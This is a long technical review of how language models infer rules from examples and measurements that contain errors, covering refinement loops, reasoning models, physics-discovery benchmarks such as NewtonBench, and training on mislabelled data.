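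DeepSeek-V3 solved more than four-fifths of the tasks in bases 7 and 9, while GPT-4o solved almost none. Li and colleagues don't establish why, but even in 2024, not all language models failed in unfamiliar bases. However, DeepSeek-V3 had no comparable advantage on the ciphers, so success with one kind of unfamiliar rule is weak evidence of success with another.

The wrong sums in these experiments all supported ordinary addition, whereas the errors in the ciphers were random letters. When one example in ten was wrong, DeepSeek-V3 scored an average of 11 points lower on the sums and 6 points lower on the ciphers. This fits the idea that errors do more harm when they support a familiar rule, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. A fairer test would use both kinds of error in both groups of tasks, with random digits in some sums and Caesar outputs in some Atbash examples.

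### Recitation or sound inference

Li and colleagues conclude that inductive reasoning in current models "essentially operates through pattern matching rather than abstract induction". Favouring familiar patterns can be reasonable, however, because any learner with limited data needs a prior, and it makes sense to expect common rules more often than rare ones. If the only evidence is that c became x, both Atbash and a Caesar shift of 21 fit, and Caesar is the better guess if it is the more common cipher. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of Caesar and Atbash tasks, which puts a learner with realistic expectations at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues accept that specialised methods are not necessarily bad for familiar tasks, but argue that an ideal system should have general ones as well.

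This defence works when there is little evidence, but it doesn't excuse the published failures. In the base-9 response, the true rule fits six more sums than the model's rule. Under the same noise model as before, "add 10" would need prior odds of more than 10²³ to 1 over the true rule to outweigh that. It's hard to see why it would have higher prior odds at all, since adding two numbers and then 10 is not a common operation. The model seems to have started from a familiar rule and patched it without considering base 9. That is a failure to search for alternatives and check the result, rather than a rational preference for common rules.

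Still, "pattern matching" is too broad a description. DeepSeek-V3 passed ten tests in base 7 on most tasks, which it couldn't have done by reciting ordinary addition. It may have recognised base 7 as one of many rules it already knew, but choosing the known rule that best fits the evidence is a form of induction, and the Bayesian learners described earlier do the same. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and note that the models that did better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the counterfactual ones too.

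Newer models also show some evidence of rule induction. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests models in text games with hidden rules, found that models that stated the rules more accurately tended to play more efficiently. The correlation was 0.54 for models, compared with 0.85 for people. The models' ability varied considerably from task to task.

The Atbash and base-9 failures don't show whether a model gives familiar rules too much weight or fails to generate the alternatives. An experimenter could test this by showing it the same examples with both rules written out and asking which fits better. If the model then chose correctly, the main problem would be generating the right rule. If it still chose the familiar one, the problem would be how it weighs the evidence.

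## How written reasoning and revision build an error into the rule

A model that misses the right rule at first can try again, either in a loop that shows it where its rule failed or through long reasoning before it answers. Both methods often help when the examples are correct, but they can turn a correct rule into an incorrect one when an example is wrong, because the correct rule fails whenever the model checks it against that example.

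### The refinement loop

In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, rule refinement works as follows:

1. The model reads the seen examples and proposes up to five rules.
2. An interpreter runs each rule on every seen example. The rule's score is the share of outputs it reproduces.
3. The loop selects the rule with the highest score in that round.
4. If that rule reproduces every output, the loop stops and returns it. Otherwise the model receives a list of the failed examples, each with its input, the "expected output" and the rule's actual output. Above the list is the sentence "This rule does not work for the following examples."
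5. The model writes new rules, and the process repeats from step 2, for at most three rounds.

With clean examples, the loop improves accuracy. On List Functions, proposing five rules instead of one raised GPT-4's task accuracy by 10 points, and allowing two more rounds added nearly 9. On MiniSCAN, where the model works out a grammar that translates made-up words into colour names, three rounds with one rule each raised task accuracy from 46% to 95%, but proposing five rules per round gave only 85%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the loop may overfit here, since it selects rules only by how well they reproduce the seen examples. Overfitting can happen even if all the examples are correct.

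Now take the list task in which example 5 turns [4, 9, 2, 6] into [4, 9, 6] instead of [4, 9, 2]. The table shows the feedback that several rules would produce:

| Proposed rule | Seen examples it fails | Failures where the expected output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first two numbers | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 3 of 4 |
| Remove the third number | 2, 4, 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Remove the last number (true rule) | 5 | 0 of 1 |
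| Same, with the clause about 4 | None | The loop stops |

While the model's rule is wrong, the feedback is mostly sound. Once the model has found the true rule, the only failure left is the corrupted example, and the prompt presents its wrong output as the expected one. *SpecForge (2026)*, a paper on coding agents, states formally that mixing noisy failures with informative ones makes a successful revision less likely, though this follows directly from its assumptions and isn't a measurement. A model that already has the true rule is in a worse position than the paper describes, because it receives no informative failures at all.

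The selection step makes this worse because a rule with an exception clause scores eight out of eight and ends the loop, while the true rule can score at most seven. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, the loop also compares only the rules from the current round, so the model would have to propose the true rule again for it to remain under consideration.

More attempts make a patched rule more likely to appear. If, for example, each new proposal has a 10% chance of being a patched rule that fits every observation, two rounds of five proposals have a 65% chance of producing at least one. The loop will select such a rule whenever one appears. If the model never writes a perfect fit, the true rule can still win by fitting seven of the eight observations. A model that is better at writing exceptions could therefore do worse in this loop, though the experiments don't measure that.

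This also suggests why a warning about noisy examples helped GPT-4 only partly. The warning affects which rules the model proposes, but the loop still selects the rule that reproduces the most outputs. The warning can therefore protect the true rule only if, in every round, it keeps the model from proposing a patched rule that fits better.

### Adding exceptions instead of starting again

Qiu and colleagues read the revised rules and found that the models tended to make small changes, typically adding an exception for a specific example, and rarely started again with a new idea. In one case, the model's first rule was to remove the value 2 from the list. After feedback, the model changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained a 6, and 2 otherwise.

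That clause changes the rule's output on many lists besides the example that prompted it, because a list of five random digits contains at least one 6 about 41% of the time. Qiu and colleagues report several such "if-else" additions but don't count them. They discuss them as part of how GPT-4 refines rules in general, not as a reaction to noise. A model with this habit would also add an exception for a corrupted example, where the exception has no basis.

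*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification? (2026)* found similar behaviour when the rule was wrong and the evidence was right. The experiment planted bad rules in an agent's instructions and had a language model revise the instructions after the agent failed. In 18 cases where a planted rule had caused the failure, the model never identified the rule as wrong in its diagnosis. One planted rule told the agent to round its answers. In five of the six failures caused by rounding, the model concluded that the agent had applied the rule when it wasn't required, and again added a condition restricting the rule. The sample is small, and a single coder, itself an AI assistant, classified the diagnoses.

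Small changes are a good strategy when the first rule is nearly right. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2 (2026)* tested this on hard puzzles made of coloured grids. When a Claude model revised programs that Gemini 3 Pro had written, the share of puzzles solved rose from 27.92% to 42.92%. When Claude revised its own first attempts with the same method, the share reached only 5.00%. The paper concludes that refinement is local, meaning that it can repair a rule close to the target but seldom rescues a poor one. Local changes have a further disadvantage when an example is corrupted, because a rule patched to fit that example is very close to the true one and therefore easy to reach.

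*Think Through a Bottleneck (2026)* describes a related weakness of ordinary self-refinement, in which a model edits its code directly without keeping a separate statement of the rule. These edits can produce shortcuts that fit the examples but don't recover the rule behind them.

Whether revision helps also depends heavily on who finds the fault. In *RefineBench (2025)*, Llama 4 Scout passed 6.3% of tasks at the first attempt and 5.3% after four unaided revisions. With feedback on what to fix, it reached 64.3%. A model that relies so much on feedback has little protection when the feedback is wrong. A theoretical paper, *When Does In-Context Search Help? (2026)*, explains the value of feedback in terms of search. If a model can locate the first wrong step in a failed attempt, it can rule out everything that would have followed from that step. When the rule is correct and the example is wrong,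 there is no wrong step to find, and a model that looks for one anyway will discard good reasoning.

### Hidden rules in four games

Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so they can propose, check and revise rules without an outside loop. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether this helps with rule induction. They showed models records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that followed both ordinary and invented rules. One invented chess rule was "move in a straight line, then one square diagonally", and in one dice game a roll with a prime total beat everything else. A model saw about a dozen moves or hands and had to state the rules.

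The data in this experiment were unfamiliar but not corrupted. Every game followed its rules, and the prompt described the rule as "internally consistent".

Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules, but on the invented rules, the four reasoning models did consistently worse than four models that answered without extended reasoning. For one of the chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts, o3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, were right less than 25% of the time.

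Differences in model size may explain some of these results. The R1 version had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and two of the other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Grok 3 Mini, were also fairly small. Size is less likely to explain o3's poor results compared with GPT-4o's.

The scoring could also mark a rule wrong even if it fitted every move in the record. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule meant the same as the intended one, and nobody ran the rules on new moves. But a chess piece might appear only three times in a record, which may not be enough to single out its rule. In one published error, a piece moves from c3 to f4. The intended rule is a straight line followed by one diagonal square, and the model's answer was a straight line followed by one vertical square. Both rules allow this move, the first through e3 and the second through f3, so the move doesn't show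 which rule is right.

### How an error can grow from step to step

Jin and colleagues explain their results with a set of equations in which a model's current belief m moves towards or away from the right answer y\*. At each step the model poses a sub-question, answers it and obtains some evidence g:

g = α(y\* − m) + ε

new m = m + γg

The number α measures how well the sub-question is aimed. It is 1 for a perfect question, 0 for an irrelevant one and negative for a misleading one. The term ε is random error in answering the question, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the model gives to the new evidence. If e is the distance between the belief and the right answer, then

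new e = (1 − γα)e − γε

Leaving out the random error and setting γ to 0.5, an initial error of 1 changes like this:

| Sub-questions | α | Error after 5 steps | Error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aimed | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Misleading | −0.4 | 2.5 | 6.2 |

Reasoning can fail in three ways on this account. The model can ask the wrong sub-question, make a mistake in answering it, or stop at the wrong time. Jin and colleagues claim to prove that there is always a best number of steps, after which further reasoning increases the expected error. But the proof doesn't hold in the simplest case, where α and γ stay the same throughout and α is positive. If b₀ is the initial squared error and σ² is the variance of the random error, the expected squared error after N steps is

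C + (b₀ − C)ρ^(2N)

where ρ = 1 − γα and C = γ²σ² / (1 − ρ²). This either falls towards C at every step or rises towards it at every step, depending on where it starts. With γ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and both b₀ and σ² equal to 1, the error is 0.61 after one step and 0.47 after two, and it settles at 0.39 without ever rising again. The proof treats the accumulated random error as growing without limit, but each new step also shrinks the errors left by earlier ones. Longer reasoning can still do harm in these equations if the later questions are misleading, but not simply because it is longer.

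A corrupted example would also behave differently from the random error in the equations. Random errors vary from step to step and partly cancel out, whereas a corrupted example is the same each time the model returns to it. Suppose a model has the right rule but keeps revising it to fit example 5, which is corrupted. The revisions move it towards a patched rule at a distance of 1 from the true one. With the well-aimed values from the table, its error grows from 0 to 0.4 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.92 after five, even though each step would be sound if the example were correct. The refinement loop creates this situation because, once the model has the true rule, example 5 is the only failure the loop reports. The numbers are only an illustration, since rules are not really points in a space.

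Jin and colleagues also had two annotators sort the failed responses of three of the reasoning models. Mistakes in answering a sub-question made up between 79% and 95% of failures, depending on the model and the game. The most common kind, which they call "math overuse", alone accounted for 40% to 61%. In one example, a chess piece moves in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. The model lists moves with differences of (2, 8) and (2, 11), where the 2 is a clue to the real rule. It then calculates the straight-line distance of another move as about 7.28 and gives the rule that the piece can go anywhere within a distance of about 8. A move of (2, 11) covers a distance of more than 11, so the rule contradicts an example the model had just listed.

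As in the base-9 response described earlier, the examples were correct, and the model could have rejected its rule by checking it against them. When some examples are corrupted, a model that checks carefully and insists on a perfect fit instead rejects the true rule.

### Noise in other kinds of task

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested how reasoning models handle bad information. They provide only indirect evidence on this question because neither involves inferring a rule from examples.

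Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, gave 24 models tasks that required them to talk to users or call software tools, then added errors to the users' messages or the tools' outputs while keeping the tasks solvable. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. When they read the reasoning models' responses, Wang and colleagues found that these models often took noise for an important signal and built elaborate arguments that made sense of it. This resembles writing an exception clause for a typing mistake. But they don't report how often it happened, and their results don't show that reasoning generally makes the damage worse. Several of the models can run with extended reasoning on or off. The table shows how much of their original score they lost when the tools returned noisy outputs:

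| Model | Customer service, reasoning off | Customer service, reasoning on | Search, reasoning off | Search, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32% | 22% | 15% | 17% |
| GLM-4.6 | 35% | 25% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40% | 36% | 23% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 47% | 29% | 19% |

For three of these models, reasoning reduced the relative loss in customer service and increased it in search. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse. Where reasoning increased the relative loss, it often didn't lower the score with noise, because it had also raised the score without noise. With reasoning on, Qwen3-Max lost a larger share of its search score, but its score with noise was still higher, at 0.33 compared with 0.24 with reasoning off.

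Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, introduced NoisyBench, which adds irrelevant material to questions from eleven existing datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when the prompt included an unrelated document, and to 48.0 when it included a misleading passage written to resemble the question. The largest drop for any model was about 80%, but this was measured with a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. The same model's ordinary average fell by about 45%.

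Lee and colleagues also found that models wrote more reasoning and got fewer answers right as the irrelevant material became more similar to the question. They think the models mistake the material for useful information. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because a confusing prompt could cause both. In their tests with misleading passages, training raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 24.6 to 31.5 when it rewarded correct answers, and to 33.4 when it also rewarded picking out the helpful information.

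In these tests, the model does best to ignore the noise, which it doesn't need to answer the questions. A corrupted example is harder to ignore because it looks like the other examples, which the model needs to find the rule.

### Looking for cases that break the rule

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tests more directly how models revise their rules. It is based on an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and let them test other sets of three. Many people guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two" and tested sets such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The rule allowed any increasing sequence, so testing sets that matched their guess could never show them that it was too narrow.

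FalsifyBench uses categories instead of numbers. The model might see a bat, a bird and another vertebrate when the hidden rule is "animals". If it guesses "vertebrates" and tests a dog, an eagle and a shark, the answer will be yes whether or not the guess is right. Testing three insects would reveal the mistake. Each model played 100 games of up to 20 turns, and a second copy of the same model answered its tests.

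The reasoning models GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, did best, finding the rule in 75% and 68% of games. The best model without extended reasoning found it in 41%. However, two small reasoning models, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, found it in only 12% and 21% of games, worse than any model without extended reasoning.

Across the twelve models, those that more often ran tests they expected to confirm their current guess tended to have lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.78). Such tests made up between 66% and 82% of the total for the models without extended reasoning, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow, and only a test that doesn't fit such a guess can expose the error. If the guess were too broad, the useful tests would be ones that fit it.

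The models answering the tests also made errors. Human checks found that most were 85% to 95% accurate, so the game unintentionally included corrupted feedback. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no credible effect of these errors on success, but they checked only one test and one final guess per game. If answers are right 90% of the time, about 65% of games with ten tests contain at least one wrong answer to a test, but checking a single test finds an error in only 10% of games. Many of the games they counted as free of errors must therefore have contained some, which would hide much of any real effect.

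Looking for disconfirming cases is also less safe when the evidence may be wrong. In the list task, a model that searches for an example that breaks "remove the last number" will immediately find example 5. If it treats one failure as decisive, as the game's scoring does, it will abandon the true rule. A player who doubts an answer in FalsifyBench can test a similar set of items, but a model with eight fixed examples can only check whether the failure fits a pattern in the others.

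### When more reasoning helps

Reasoning helps when a model uses it to consider other rules and compare them with all the evidence, but does harm when the model uses it to defend or repair its first guess, so these results are less contradictory than they appear. In experiments by Li and colleagues with one bad example in ten, written reasoning greatly improved DeepSeek-V3's results on the Caesar cipher but worsened them on the Keyboard cipher. This may be because the Keyboard cipher follows no arithmetic pattern, so calculating letter distances doesn't reveal the rule, though Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Reasoning doesn't make the outcome stable either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved a different set of Atbash tasks when one example was wrong than when all were correct.

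The capability of the model matters too. The reasoning models that did badly in the four games date from early 2025, and those that did badly in FalsifyBench were small. On *MatheMagic*, the benchmark of arithmetic with altered rules, GPT-5 got 87.7% of answers right from 512 examples without being told the rule, and 83.7% with the rule and no examples. GPT-4o-mini did far better with the rule (71.4%) than with the examples (47.3%). The poor results of reasoning models on unfamiliar rules may therefore be weak evidence about current ones. But those 512 examples were all correct, so GPT-5's score doesn't show whether a strong model would recognise a mistake or explain it away.

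A model that never found the true rule and one that found it but then changed it to fit corrupted observations may both fail the test examples, so final answers alone can't show where the failure began. An experimenter could separate the two cases by stopping the reasoning at several points, asking for the current rule, and running it on both the seen and the test examples. If the true rule appears early and is later replaced by one that fits more seen examples but fewer test examples, the extra reasoning has built the error into the rule. If the true rule never appears, the problem lies in the search for alternative rules. The experimenter could check the rule in the same way after each round of a refinement loop.

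Including tasks where an exception is real would also help. In one version of the list task, only one list begins with 4, and its odd output is a typing mistake. In another, three lists begin with 4, and all lose their next-to-last number because the true rule requires it. A model that always adds exceptions would pass the second version and fail the first, while a model that treats every odd output as a mistake would do the opposite. To pass both, a model has to add the exception only when there is enough evidence for it.

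## Inferring physical laws from noisy measurements

When every reading is slightly off, as with the weights hung on a spring, a model can't correct the data by discarding a single bad example. It may find the right kind of law with slightly wrong constants or, if the errors are large, a different law that fits the readings about as well.

### Blurred constants, then rival equations

Suppose the force between two objects is proportional to 1/rᵖ, where r is the distance between them, and a learner has to work out p. It takes ten readings at r = 1 and ten at r = 10, each with a random error of typical relative size σ. On a logarithmic scale the law is a straight line with slope −p, and the standard error of the estimated slope is

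σ / (√20 × 1.15) ≈ 0.19σ

where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. A 10% error in each reading therefore leaves p uncertain by about 0.02. Whether this matters depends on which other values of p are plausible. The table asks whether the readings can tell 2.5 from the constant e (about 2.718), and 3/7 from 0.43:

| Typical error | Uncertainty in p | 2.5 or e? | 3/7 or 0.43? |
|---|---|---|---|
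| 0.01% | 0.00002 | Clear | Clear |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | Clear | Clear |
| 1% | 0.002 | Clear | Can't tell |
| 10% | 0.02 | Clear | Can't tell |
| 50% | 0.1 | Doubtful | Can't tell |

As measurement noise increases, estimates of a law's constants become less precise first. Clearly different equations become indistinguishable only when the noise is much greater. Corrupted examples can also leave a learner with too little evidence to identify the true rule, but measurement noise weakens the evidence gradually.

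Where the learner takes its readings matters as much as how accurate they are. If it had taken them at r = 1 and r = 1.1 instead, p would be 24 times more uncertain.

### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find laws like these by experiment. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics. To stop models from reciting known laws, it alters 12 familiar laws to make 108 new ones, like the counterfactual tasks described earlier. In one altered law of gravity, the force falls with the 1.5th power of distance instead of the square. Three models that had to guess the laws without data got none right.

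Each law appears in three settings. In the simplest, the agent (a model that acts over several turns) measures the law's output directly. In the other two, it has to infer the law from indirect measurements, such as using the time an echo takes to return to find a law for the speed of sound. The agent chooses up to 20 sets of inputs in each of ten rounds, then submits an equation. Symbolic accuracy is the share of tasks in which this equation is equivalent to the true one. An overall scaling constant may take any value, but exponents have to match. A language model judges equivalence, and it agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs.

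The table gives symbolic accuracy (%) with noise-free readings:

| Model | Without code interpreter | With code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 18.9 |

Even GPT-5 fell from 90.3% on the easiest tasks to 40.3% on the hardest.

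### Losses from very small errors

Zheng and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the readings at four levels, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and tested GPT-5-mini. Even the lowest level cut its accuracy by 12–16%. Accuracy kept falling as the noise increased to 0.1, though they plot those results without giving the numbers. The equations' predictive error stayed fairly stable throughout. Giving the model a code interpreter did not change its tolerance of noise.

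The first loss is surprising. If 0.0001 means an error of 0.01%, then by the calculation above twenty readings would determine an exponent to within a few hundred-thousandths. Rival laws must still be distinguishable at that level, so something else must have caused the loss.

The scoring may partly explain why accuracy fell while predictive error hardly moved. The judge's instructions include an example in which an exponent of 2.02 is wrong because the true value is 2. A model that submits its fitted exponent without rounding it to a more likely value can therefore fail even if its equation predicts almost perfectly. Rounding can also give the wrong exponent, since some of the altered laws have exponents such as 3/7 and e.

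The prompt also described the readings as perfectly accurate in the clean condition but warned of random noise in the noisy one. A model that expects noise might attribute a small mismatch to the sensors when the real cause is that it has the wrong law. To test this, an experimenter could give the warning with clean readings. Another possible explanation is that the noise was a fixed amount instead of a percentage. In one published gravity task, the force between two unit masses one unit apart is about 0.00007, so an error of 0.0001 would be larger than the force itself, although the agent could choose heavier masses.

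This result comes from one small model from 2025 and is easy to overstate. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes performance on NewtonBench as halving under minimal noise, a much larger loss than Zheng and colleagues report. Newer models have been tested on NewtonBench, but not necessarily with noise. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026) reports results for several Gemini models and a Muse model with the noise switched off.

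### How a code interpreter can hurt

With a code interpreter, the weakest models did better and the strongest did slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues think weak models use it for arithmetic they can't do reliably, while strong ones use it to fit equations, accept one that is good enough and stop exploring.

In two published attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to infer a law in which heat depends on the 2.5th power of a quantity c. Without the interpreter, the model found that doubling c multiplied the heat by about 5.7, calculated an exponent of about 2.5 and confirmed it with new readings. With the interpreter, it tested several simple formulas, such as one with c² in place of c, and found that each was wrong. It then submitted the textbook law, which its first test had already ruled out.

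The broader evidence is weaker than this example. Zheng and colleagues counted words such as "what if" and "alternatively" as signs of exploration, and words such as "verify", "fit" and "calculate" as signs of refining an existing idea. The share of exploration words in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning dropped sharply when it could run code even once. But a model that can run code will naturally write "calculate" more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash also took fewer readings with the interpreter, 14 per task instead of 23. GPT-4.1 cut back even more, from 81 to 31, and its accuracy tripled, so fewer readings don't necessarily mean worse results. Zheng and colleagues call their evidence suggestive rather than causal. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy clearly fell, by nearly ten points, but GPT-5's drop of 2.6 points could be chance.

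### Recovery that fails in steps

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares several candidate laws. A language model proposes the candidates, and the system takes its next measurement where their predictions differ most. Conventional software then fits each candidate to all the data so far. The system also refits the leading candidate to random resamples of the data, and gives it less weight if the result varies between them. On NewtonBench laws that it could measure directly, the system reached 67.6% symbolic accuracy with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 6.5% on its own.

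As Kabra and colleagues added noise, prediction error rose smoothly but recovery of the true law fell in steps. They suggest that noise at first makes the constants less certain but leaves the form of the law identifiable. Beyond some noise level, they argue, other laws fit the available readings equally well, so recovery drops.

That is what the theory predicts, but the steps could also come from how they measured recovery. In their text, they describe the pattern in terms of symbolic accuracy, but their chart's caption labels the bars "exact accuracy", which they define as a predictive error below 0.01. A cut-off like this turns a smooth rise in error into a sudden failure on each task, even if the form of the law never changes.

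Kabra and colleagues' scoring may also explain why recovery held up at first in their study, whereas GPT-5-mini lost accuracy at the lowest noise level on NewtonBench. They present one law as correctly recovered although an exponent in it was about 1% off. The NewtonBench judge rejects an exponent of 2.02 instead of 2, which is also 1% off.

A similar caution applies to their tests on gene networks, where the system has to work out which genes switch others on or off. With moderate noise, the share of networks it recovered completely fell sharply, while its score for individual links declined slowly. Some of that difference arises because complete recovery requires every link to be right. If a network has five links and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it recovers 77% of networks completely. At 80% per link, it recovers only 33%.

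### Choosing among candidate laws

Several laws usually fit noisy data fairly well, so a learner has to choose between them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* using SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems from current research. In one version, the model gets real measurements and tries to beat the published formulas. In the other, it queries a simulator that follows an altered law, with errors modelled on those in the real data. GPT-6, the best of 14 models, recovered the complete altered law in 42% of the simulated problems.

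On part of the real data, Huang and colleagues used measurements the model hadn't seen to score every formula it tried. On their scale, 0.5 matches the best published formula and 1 is a perfect prediction. GPT-5.4-mini's submissions scored 0.14 lower on average than its best candidates. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. Several models found candidates of similar quality but differed considerably in what they submitted.

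Even an ideal learner would show some gap, because Huang and colleagues identified the best candidate with data that the model couldn't use. In a more informative test, they had GPT-5.4-mini solve each problem several times and then choose among its own final answers. In 60% of cases with five attempts, another answer was at least as good as the chosen one on both predictive fit and scientific validity, and better on at least one. When the number of attempts rose from 5 to 20, the best available answers improved by about five points on each measure, but the chosen answers improved by less than two.

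A close fit is also a poor guide to whether a law is scientifically valid. When two models' laws for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting law was more scientifically valid in only about 54% of comparisons, counting ties in validity as half. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that doesn't exist. Like an exception clause, the false peak improves the fit in one narrow range by adding something the true law lacks.

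### Recognising heavy noise

Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. A language model agent places particles, asks for their positions at chosen times and, after up to 16 rounds, submits a formula and a written explanation. The agent passes if its prediction error is below 10% and a language model using an expert's marking guide scores its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. At the standard noise level of 5%, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and half at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% at least once in five.

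Wiemann and colleagues raised the noise for these two models in two of the worlds, and they plot the scores at each level without listing them. In a world with two particles and a force that fades quickly with distance, explanation scores collapsed once noise passed 20%. In a world with 26 particles and a constant drift, Claude Opus 4.7 still scored highly at 50%. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the number of particles. Averaging over 20 similar particles reduces random error by a factor of about 4.5, which isn't possible in the two-particle world.

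They also publish part of Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning at 50% noise. The model noticed that two identical experiments had given quite different positions for the same particle after half a second. It considered whether the cause was large measurement errors or a chaotic system. Then it worked out that a force of the expected strength would have moved the particle by only 0.0125 units in that time, while the errors seemed to be about 3 units. It decided to run much longer experiments, in which the particle would move further, and to average over many trials.

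### What a repeated measurement can show

An agent that chooses its own inputs can submit the same input again if an output looks odd, but a model with a fixed set of examples can't.

In the earlier noise model, 10% of outputs are wrong and each error can take 1,000 forms. If the odd output was a random mistake, a repeat measurement has a 90% chance of giving the ordinary output and a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the same odd one. If the exception is real, these chances are reversed. A repeat that gives either output therefore shifts the odds between the two explanations by a factor of 9,000. If it gives the ordinary output, this shift is enough to overturn the preference for a short exception clause that one odd example can create.

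When every reading is slightly wrong, repeats help more slowly, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings. Reducing an error of 3 units to 0.0125 would take 57,600 repeats of the half-second experiment. But the distance the particle moves under a steady force grows with the square of the time. After five seconds it would have moved about 1.25 units, and six repeats would reduce the error to about that size. Claude Opus 4.7 was therefore right to plan both longer experiments and more of them.

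Repeated measurements also use up readings that could test something new. Ten readings at each of two distances give a precise exponent if the law is a power law, but they can't show whether it is one. The NewtonBench agents could have done both, since they were allowed up to 200 readings per task and GPT-5-mini took about 21 in the noise-free runs. But the prompt for agents with a code interpreter told them not to call the same tool twice with identical parameters. This rule seems to be about running code, but an agent could easily think it forbids repeated measurements too.

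Repeating a measurement exposes only errors that change from one reading to the next. A clerk who always carries at 10 will give the same wrong sum every time, and a learner who asks twice will become more confident in it. Repeating an experiment that can't reveal a mistake has the same effect. In another of the simulated worlds, where the force regularly reverses direction, Claude Opus 4.7 once guessed a constant law from the first moments of motion. It then chose even shorter experiments, in which the reversal was undetectable, and submitted the wrong law. Repeating them would only have supported its guess. In a second run, the same model measured over longer times and found the reversal.

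## When the corrupted examples are in the training data

A model can't measure its training data again, but the data may contain thousands of other examples of the same rule. Small networks have learned an arithmetic rule almost perfectly with a third of their examples wrong, while also memorising the wrong answers. Language models also tolerate many random errors in training, but they do worse when the errors are consistent with one another or match mistakes they already tend to make.

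### How correct examples reinforce one another

For each training example, software computes a gradient, the small change to the weights that would bring the network's answer closer to the one in the data. It adds up the gradients of many examples and uses the sum to adjust the weights. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) proposes that correctly labelled examples have similar gradients, which add up to a large change in the weights, while the gradients of mislabelled examples are less alike.

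In an idealised version, every gradient has length 1, all the correct ones point the same way, and the random errors point in unrelated directions. The sum of k unrelated gradients has a typical length of only √k:

| Training examples | Push from correct examples | Push from errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 2 are wrong | 8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000, of which 2,000 are wrong | 8,000 | 45 |

The noise rate is the same in both rows, but the correct examples outweigh the errors by about 6 to 1 in the first and 179 to 1 in the second. Real gradients don't match these ratios exactly, partly because every wrong label also lowers the score of the right answer.

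Once a network has learned the rule, further training changes it mainly in response to the corrupted examples, so it can go on to memorise them. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that this needn't damage the rule, because the gradients of the corrupted examples are too weak to interfere with those of the correct ones.

### Learning the rule and memorising the mistakes

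Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, in which 60 + 50 = 13. They used half of the 9,409 possible sums and assigned random answers to 35% of them. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the sums it hadn't seen and also reproduced the roughly 1,600 wrong answers in its training data.

The network used different neurons to memorise the wrong answers and to apply the rule. Some neurons had weights that rose and fell in regular waves, which suits a rule whose answers wrap around in a circle. When Doshi and colleagues removed the least regular neurons first, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorised but still solved new sums. Removing the most regular neurons first had the opposite effect.

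They also tried weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero and so discourages memorising. With enough weight decay, the network scored 100% on new sums but about 65% on its training data, because it gave the true answer wherever the data were wrong. The true rule in the list task also looks flawed in this way, since it fits only seven of the eight examples.

With very high noise or too few examples, the network memorised its whole training set and did no better than chance on new sums. It tolerated more noise when it trained on more of the 9,409 sums.

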